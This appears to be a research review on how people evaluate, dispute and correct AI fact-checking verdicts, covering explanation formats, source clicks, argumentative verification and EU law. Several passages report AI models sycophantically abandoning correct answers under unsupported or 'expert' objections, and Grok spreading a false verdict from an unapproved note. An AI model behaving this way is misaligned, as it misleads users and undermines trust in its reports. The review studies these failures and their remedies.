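| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The table supports a milder conclusion than the paper's abstract, which says that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The full chain of thought increased acceptance of right answers but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, and two-sided arguments slightly fewer, which fits the GPT-3.5 results. But with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, the experiment could reliably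 detect only differences of about 20 points or more, and the differences in acceptance of wrong answers were all much smaller.

The participants also had no source documents to open, only a chain of thought about, for example, a chemistry problem. This experiment therefore tests whether reasoning persuades people, not whether they can use it to check the answer.

### Formats that people like and formats they can check

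People are poor judges of which explanations help them. In the exam experiment, participants said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full chain of thought. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so only the chain of thought came from the process that produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that need separate tests.

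Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how the layout of the steps affects checking. They showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single mistake in some of the chains. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller questions, but they were better at finding and locating a mistake in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also reported more mistakes in correct chains, and they trusted the reasoning highly but were not very willing to check it. Of the 42 planted mistakes, 36 were in maths and logic problems, so the best layout for a fact-check may be different.

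Omissions in a chain of reasoning, such as a missing search in a verification chain, are especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined how people respond to flawed reasoning and found a low detection rate for omissions. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which answers were likely to be correct. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, so a system could use it to warn readers if it appeared on the answers that were more likely to be wrong. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people trusted answers with explanations more when they ranked several answers side by side, but not when they rated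 each answer separately, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

A developer who chose a fact-check format by asking users which they liked could therefore end up with a long, neatly organised explanation that makes mistakes harder to find.

### How often people open a source

Most chatbots and AI search tools supply evidence as links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. People clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. On these pages, they were also less likely to click an ordinary search result than on pages without a summary (8% against 15%) and more likely to end their browsing session (26% against 16%).

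The researchers could match clicks only to the first three sources in each summary, and they retrieved the summaries in April, after the searches. Many of the searches probably had nothing to do with checking a claim. Still, roughly four in ten people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the source, which is far above 1%.

People click more in experiments, but still not often. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants checked the citations for just under 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976). They trusted an answer less when they had checked. If the citations were random, people who checked them trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a study in which 12 students judged the accuracy of answers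 from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students clicked only about 12% of them. They rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5.

Links may influence people who never open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including wrong ones, while clickable sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Warren and colleagues report that people in that research opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and suggest that the sources' credibility may have mattered more than their contents. The study's researchers had made sure that the linked pages contained correct information, but chatbots' links are less dependable. When Grok cited real reports from CBS News and CNN to support its wrong verdict on a fake video, the links would have made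 the verdict look more credible.

In the experiment with 208 people, so many participants opened the evidence probably largely because it was on the same screen as the verdict. They were also being paid to assess an AI system, unlike someone scrolling through X. But participants in the citation experiments were evaluating answers too, and they seldom followed the links. A system that shows the decisive sentence from the fire brigade's log next to its verdict will therefore probably get more people to read that sentence than a system that links to the log.

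This convenience has a drawback if the system doesn't show where the sentence comes from. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of their sources so that familiar names would not sway people. Participants complained and tried to judge the documents' reliability from their format and language. Some gave more credit to documents with statistics, although statistics don't prove that a source is reliable.

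### Ten days after the AI has gone

People who judge claims better with an AI's help may not become better at checking claims themselves. Churina and colleagues tested this on 961 US adults using Althea, their system that can break a claim into sub-questions.

One group explored claims with Althea's guidance. They could look up a source's record, find existing fact-checks, examine evidence on sub-questions or read the strongest arguments on each side, and they gave provisional judgements along the way. Another group read a summary with a suggested verdict and its sources. A third group searched on their own with their usual websites and tools, and a fourth read unrelated news. Everyone then judged claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. About ten days later, those who returned judged new claims without any tools.

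| Group | Correct right after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later | Returned after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Summary verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

Guided exploration did no better than the summary verdict, either immediately or ten days later. On new claims, both groups did about as well as people who had only read unrelated news. After ten days, they had also lost most of what they had learned about the original claims, with accuracy falling from 84% to 58% in the guided exploration group and from 85% to 58% in the summary group. The researchers randomly assigned people to these two groups and the news group, so this part of the result is fairly solid. It is consistent with a smaller study they cite, in which talking to an AI about news immediately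 improved people's judgements, but their unaided accuracy declined over the next four weeks.

The summary named its sources, so the experiment compares guided steps with an explained verdict rather than a bare one. The researchers also did not plant wrong verdicts, and nearly all of the claims already had a professional fact-check that Althea could find. The high immediate scores show that people can learn right answers from a system that usually has them, but not whether guided steps help people notice when the system is wrong.

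The success of the people who searched on their own is harder to interpret. The researchers recruited this group later, so its members may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't measure. More than half did not return, and those who did may have been unusually able or motivated. By one calculation, though, those who returned had scored about 76% in the first session, only slightly above the whole group's 73%, which suggests that dropout doesn't fully explain their success.

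But a 16-point rise in people's unaided accuracy would be remarkable after one short session of ordinary searching. Some may have searched again during the follow-up, which was an online survey. Churina and colleagues also point out that these participants had worked without Althea both times, while the other two groups had practised with it and then had to work without it. Earlier research that they cite found that asking people to search online about a false claim can increase their belief in it.

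Still, practice may well teach people more than reading a finished answer, as research on learning would predict, but it is less pleasant. Participants rated the search group's follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, while nearly every other session scored at least 4.4. In interviews, many people who tried to check a claim without Althea gave up within five minutes.

### Knowledge, suspicion and errors that the evidence reveals

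Prior knowledge can make an explanation unnecessary. In the exam experiment, participants who said they knew the answer judged R1's bare answers correctly 80% of the time. Those who could not solve the problem were right 47% of the time with the bare answer and 59% with the full chain of thought. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense because people with no way to judge an answer have the most to gain from seeing the reasoning, though they are also the least able to tell whether it is sound.

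What people think they know can mislead them. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, one participant rejected a correct explanation about Alcatraz because of something they thought they remembered from touring the prison. Nearly half of the cases where people went wrong despite a correct explanation involved personal knowledge or guessing. *Trust Me on This* (2026) also found that some people ignored explanations when they felt confident about a topic.

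In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants with more general trust in the AI used the evidence less and relied more on the explanations. The correlations were weak (−0.29 and 0.26, where 0 means no relationship), but they suggest that the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict are also somewhat less likely to use the evidence against it.

Even a careful reader can catch a mistake only if something on the screen conflicts with it. Participants noticed the contradiction when GPT-3.5 labelled a claim about the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false but explained that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, as the claim implied. Such contradictions accounted for about 41% of the cases in which people correctly rejected a wrong explanation that came without passages. Anyone who read the paragraph about Scotland could also easily find the planted error about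 Alberta.

Reading more carefully may not help when necessary evidence is missing. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the ten passages lacked some of the evidence needed for 18.5% of the claims, and people who saw passages or explanations did worse on those claims. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could also mislead people with cherry-picked or out-of-context evidence, particularly if the documents are long.

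Other tools can reveal a conflict that is hard to see in text. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check statistical claims in an article using AI tools, a table of the data and a program for drawing charts. The participants checked the AI's conclusions mainly with charts. Their trust grew when several tools gave consistent results and fell when the AI's outputs were inconsistent.

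No participants in these experiments judged a photograph or video. A reader can compare a sentence with a source in seconds, but comparing a church tower with street-level photos takes more skill. When specialists disagree about whether someone has altered a recording, as they did over Borhan Street, ordinary readers are unlikely to settle the question by looking at the same frames.

### The missing experiment

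An experiment could answer the question directly by randomly assigning people to see the same AI verdicts in one of three forms: bare, with an explanation, or with a full verification chain. Half the verdicts would be right and half wrong, so that researchers could calculate the gap between people's responses to the two. A fourth group could see the evidence without any verdict, which would show whether the AI's conclusion helps at all.

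The experiment would also need different kinds of mistake. Suppose a system wrongly gives the verdict "true" to the claim that the whole centre of Graz is under water. In one version, the chain includes the fire brigade's log, which lists only two flooded streets. In a second, the system never found the log, and the chain contains only news reports of flooding in the centre. In a third, somebody has forged the log so that it supports the claim.

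A full chain should help most in the first version, because the evidence contradicts the verdict. In the second, a reader might notice that the system never looked for an official record. In the third, the chain has no visible flaw, and it could make people more confident in the wrong verdict than the word "true" alone would. An average over all three versions could hide both the benefit and the harm.

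Participants should be able to answer "right", "wrong" or "not sure", and those who answer "wrong" should identify the faulty step. To detect a difference of 10 points between two groups, researchers would need about 380 independent judgements of wrong verdicts in each group, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar. The items should include photographs and videos. Half of the participants given a full chain should see the evidence open beside the verdict, and the other half should get links to it, because most chatbots now supply evidence that way.

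## How can someone dispute an AI verdict and get it corrected?

A reader who finds the faulty step in a verification chain still has to get the verdict changed. Suppose an AI system published the five-step check, and the Graz resident knows that the pharmacy closed last year. If the resident only writes "Your check is wrong", the operator has nothing to examine. The resident has to name the faulty step and supply evidence against it, such as a dated photo of the same corner with the pharmacy's sign gone.

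The system then needs a rule for changing the verdict. The tram stop and the church tower may still establish where the picture was taken, but if the sign came down last year, the picture cannot show Monday's flood. The verdict has to change from "real" to "right place, wrong date", and somebody has to recheck the concert poster.

Finally, someone must have a duty to examine the objection and respond to it. They need not accept it, since the resident may be thinking of a different pharmacy.

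### Arguing with a chatbot

Most people who disagree with a chatbot's verdict can only tell the chatbot that they disagree. If it changes its answer, they may have corrected a mistake or talked it out of a correct verdict. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured which happens more often. They gave language models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. Another assistant, described as a specialist, then gave the opposite answer without any reasons.

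The effect on accuracy depends on three numbers:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

Here a is the share of first answers that are right, b is the share of wrong answers that the model changes, and h is the share of right answers that it changes. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right (a = 0.9), then changes 10% of its right answers (h = 0.1) and 20% of its wrong ones (b = 0.2). It loses nine right answers and gains two, so its score drops to 83, even though it was twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. To break even, it would have to be nine times as likely.

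All five models in the main test lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one after an objection, but the difference was too small to prevent the loss. In a smaller test of four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid losing accuracy.

The objector's supposed status also affected some models, and a user can easily claim to be an expert such as a forensic analyst. GPT-4o mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers when a "specialist" disagreed, compared with 10.0% when the same disagreement was anonymous.

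In this experiment the other assistant disagreed with every answer, whereas real users choose what to dispute. If half of the disputed verdicts were wrong, a model would become more accurate by changing wrong answers even slightly more often than correct ones. But people also dispute correct verdicts that they dislike.

Wrong answers are also easier to correct on yes-or-no questions, because a model that drops the wrong answer is left with the right one. On open questions, such as where someone took a photograph, it still has to find the right answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in conversational question answering, challenges with no content made models abandon correct answers, but neither these challenges nor asking again corrected wrong ones.

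Newer models are often less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models on code, reports and exam questions. On one set of very hard exam questions, mistaken criticism made Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandon 70.2% of its correct answers, compared with 7.5% for Gemini 4.0 Argon. A complaint without details lowered the models' confidence equally in correct and incorrect work. Telling a model to stand firm made it also reject valid hints.

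Bui's remedy is to have the model write down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence before it reads the user's reply. If the user complains vaguely about a well-supported claim, the model keeps the claim and asks what exactly is wrong. If the complaint is specific, the model checks that point. On the exam questions, this reduced Flash-Lite's false reversals to 14.9% and Argon's to 6.2%. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little. An evidence ledger could serve the same purpose in a fact-check, because it records what the system found before anyone objected.

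Even a justified correction may reach only one user, or last only a day, as Grok's correction about the girl in Gaza did. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a system that logs every attempted correction, whether it accepts or resists it, and admits an error only when the log contains a matching change. The system resists unsupported corrections to strongly held beliefs but accepts them for weakly held ones, even when its stored documents contradict the user. A hostile user can therefore rewrite any weakly held belief. This is a serious gap for breaking news, where a careful system should hold most beliefs weakly.

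### A formula that shows what an objection changes

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, replace the conversation with a calculation. A language model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, then rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. A longer version adds arguments for and against each of the first two. A fixed formula then combines the ratings. With one argument on each side, it is

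score = b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if the support S is at least as strong as the attack A

score = b − b × (A − S) if the attack is stronger

where b is the claim's base score, its starting point before the arguments count. The verdict is "true" if the final score is above 0.5.

Take the invented claim that trams in Graz stopped running on Monday. The support is a notice from the tram company, with a strength of 0.85. The attack is a set of passengers' posts that show trams moving that afternoon, with a strength of 0.70. From a neutral base score of 0.5, the result is

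0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, so the verdict is "true"

A challenger then shows that an archive mislabelled the notice, which dates from a storm two years earlier. The strength of the support falls to 0.40:

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.35, so the verdict is "false"

Anyone can see what the objection changed and by how much. The challenger also knew how far the objection had to lower the support, because with a neutral base score the stronger side always wins. Lowering the support to 0.75 would have left the verdict at "true".

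Freedman and colleagues prove that adding or strengthening an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's score, and that adding or strengthening an argument against it never raises the score. A chatbot offers no such guarantee. But the formula does not test whether an objection is justified, so someone still has to judge how strong each argument is. In the paper's example, a user lowers the strength of an opposing argument from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning is fallacious, which corrects the verdict from "false" to "true". A user who did the same to a sound argument could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

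Duplicates are another weakness. When one side has several arguments, the formula combines them like this:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃)

If someone submits two more copies of the old tram notice, each with a strength of 0.40, the combined support rises to 0.784 and the verdict returns to "true". GauntletScore's rule of counting shared evidence only once would prevent this.

In the experiments, the model set all the strengths itself and wrote its arguments without looking anything up, so each strength is itself a bare verdict. The table compares the method, using one argument on each side, with asking the model directly whether a claim is true. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would score 50%.

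| Test | Direct question | Arguments, neutral base score | Arguments, base score set by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step reasoning | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical exam claims | 74% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medical exam claims | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| Average of all 22 tests | 67% | 61% | 67% |

With a neutral base score, as in the tram example, the method did worse than a direct question in 21 of the 22 tests. When the model set the base score, the method was about as accurate as a direct question. But that base score is the model's confidence in the claim before it weighs any arguments, and the model gives no reasons for it that someone could dispute. If the model had given the tram claim a base score of 0.8, the same challenge would have discredited the only supporting evidence, but the claim would still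 have scored 0.56 and been rated "true".

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rate arguments better. Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested the method with human users.

### Experts as auditors of disputed verdicts

Assigning a person to judge each objection is slower, but it can work well. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tried this on long research reports written by AI. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields, and hid 143 test claims with known answers among them. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of these, such as swapping the findings of two papers. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly when they worked without the researchers' AI checkers.

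The researchers then used a procedure called Audit-then-Score. An AI agent checks every claim, and where it disagrees with the recorded verdict, it must submit its own verdict with evidence and reasons. An auditor, here the expert, accepts the change only if the agent's case is stronger than the existing one. The researchers then release a new version of the record with a log of the changes. They score the agent only after this, so it doesn't lose points for being right when the record was wrong.

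| Round | Agent the experts audited | Experts' accuracy on test claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The experts did not simply copy the agents. The first agent was right on about 73% of the test claims, and the experts were right on more after auditing it. Experts kept their answer about five times in six when only they had been right, and switched four times in five when only this agent had been right. But when both had been wrong, which happened on 11.2% of the claims, the expert never found the right answer, so a dispute can correct an error only if one of the parties has noticed it.

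Huang and colleagues also calculated that if the auditors had handled only a quarter of the disputes, accuracy after the first round would have been 66.4%, compared with 80.4% when they handled all of them. Most of the benefit therefore depended on someone answering the disputes. Later rounds needed less work, and the three audits together took about a third of the experts' total time.

The results show that the whole procedure worked, but not how much the agents' reasons contributed to the improvement. The experts always saw the reasons along with the verdicts, and Huang and colleagues report no comparison with experts who saw verdicts alone. They also had no group that rechecked the claims without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from checking the same claims a second, third and fourth time.

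### The draft note that Grok repeated

On 18 October 2025, the American news channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large crowd in Boston at a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. Grok repeatedly told X users that the footage was from 2017. This false verdict spread widely before anyone responsible for checking it had approved it.

BBC Verify traced the error to an apparent source, a Community Note that someone's AI program had drafted for a post with the video. The draft said the video showed a 2017 protest. It had three links about protests in Boston that year, but none supported the claim. A screenshot in Thompson's fact-check for Lead Stories (2025) shows that X had labelled the note "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". Grok apparently treated this draft as an established finding.

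People then shared screenshots of the note and of Grok's answer as evidence that protesters were exaggerating the crowd's size. One had probably copied the other, though they looked like independent checks. Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of "dishonestly sending around" an old video.

Fact-checkers refuted the claim. BBC Verify ran reverse image searches on several frames and found no copies from before the protest. Local broadcasts showed matching signs, tents and staging. Thompson compared landmarks and found that the 2017 crowd had gathered in a different part of Boston Common. PolitiFact used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had aired the footage at about 11:35 that morning, and found similar views from four Boston-area stations.

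Grok eventually corrected its answer and began citing BBC Verify after one of its journalists posted about the error on X. Cruz's post later disappeared from his account. The AI program behind the note also acknowledged its mistake, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

The challengers had a specific claim to refute and strong evidence against it, but Grok had no published rule for revising its answer. A person without the BBC's audience might have waited longer for a correction. The correction also applied only to this video. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) describes a nearly identical mistake Grok had made a month earlier. Grok said police footage of a London rally that September showed a 2020 protest in Trafalgar Square, then acknowledged the error in a reply to one user.

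### Community Notes and corrections policies

Before X displays a Community Note, users who have disagreed about other notes must agree that this one is helpful. The rule worked as intended on the Boston footage, and the draft note was never approved, but it still spread through screenshots.

The rule makes it hard for one political side to impose a note, but it doesn't require anyone to respond. CJR found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September 2025 were still unrated, so someone who proposes a sound correction may never get a decision. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, reported by Indicator, found that contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell relative to their earlier trend after X introduced Grok. If people ask Grok instead of rating notes, there are fewer volunteers to settle disputes.

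Professional fact-checkers commit more clearly to correcting their verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues note that the International Fact-Checking Network's code requires certified organisations to have an open corrections policy, and that fact-checkers revise published verdicts by hand dozens of times a year. PolitiFact revised one when Caulfield's evidence about the Nobel ceremony contradicted its article. An editor decides whether the objection is good enough, and readers can see the result. Readers can also see routine additions. PolitiFact's article on the Boston footage has a dated update about Cruz's missing post, and Lead Stories' article has a dated entry for MSNBC's statement.

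This requires editors to admit mistakes, and a correction will not reach everyone who saw the original. But it leaves a stable page that other people and AI systems can use. Some chatbots did so when they changed their answers after Full Fact published.

Automated fact-checkers mostly lack this stage. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specifies how to correct a published verdict. They suggest borrowing from belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. The classic theory requires the agent to accept the new information, much as an overly agreeable chatbot does. A later version lets the agent reject information that is not credible enough. A fact-checking system built this way would still need a test of credibility, which for the Graz objection means someone has to look at the resident's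 photograph.

### What EU law offers

EU law gives people some rights when an authority, company or platform acts on a wrong AI verdict, but far fewer when a chatbot only publishes one. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to have independent auditors check each year how they reduce risks. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they go into use. Kekatos and colleagues point out that neither law names fact-checking systems. These duties may improve a system overall, but they do not get a verdict corrected for the person disputing it.

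Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, so a suspect might invoke the article if officers had relied on an AI verdict that a video was genuine. The list does not include general chatbots that answer questions on social media. Article 85 lets people complain to a supervisory authority about breaches of the Act, but a wrong answer is not in itself a breach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so anyone relying on Article 86 should check when it takes effect for the system concerned.

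The Digital Services Act is more useful to someone whose post a platform removes or demotes because an AI system judged it false. The platform must give its reasons and disclose whether it used automation. All but the smallest platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months after the decision, and they may not leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. A user who loses can go to a certified dispute-settlement body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court. This procedure has most of what a successful challenge needs, including someone obliged to respond. But a false reply from Grok does not restrict the post it appears under, so the person who posted a genuine video has no platform decision to appeal.

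If a verdict contains a false statement about an identifiable person, that person may be able to demand a correction under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, or sue for defamation under national law. But a resident of Graz who can prove that a chatbot is wrong about a flood would probably have to rely on the company's feedback form if the error neither names them nor leads to any restriction on them.
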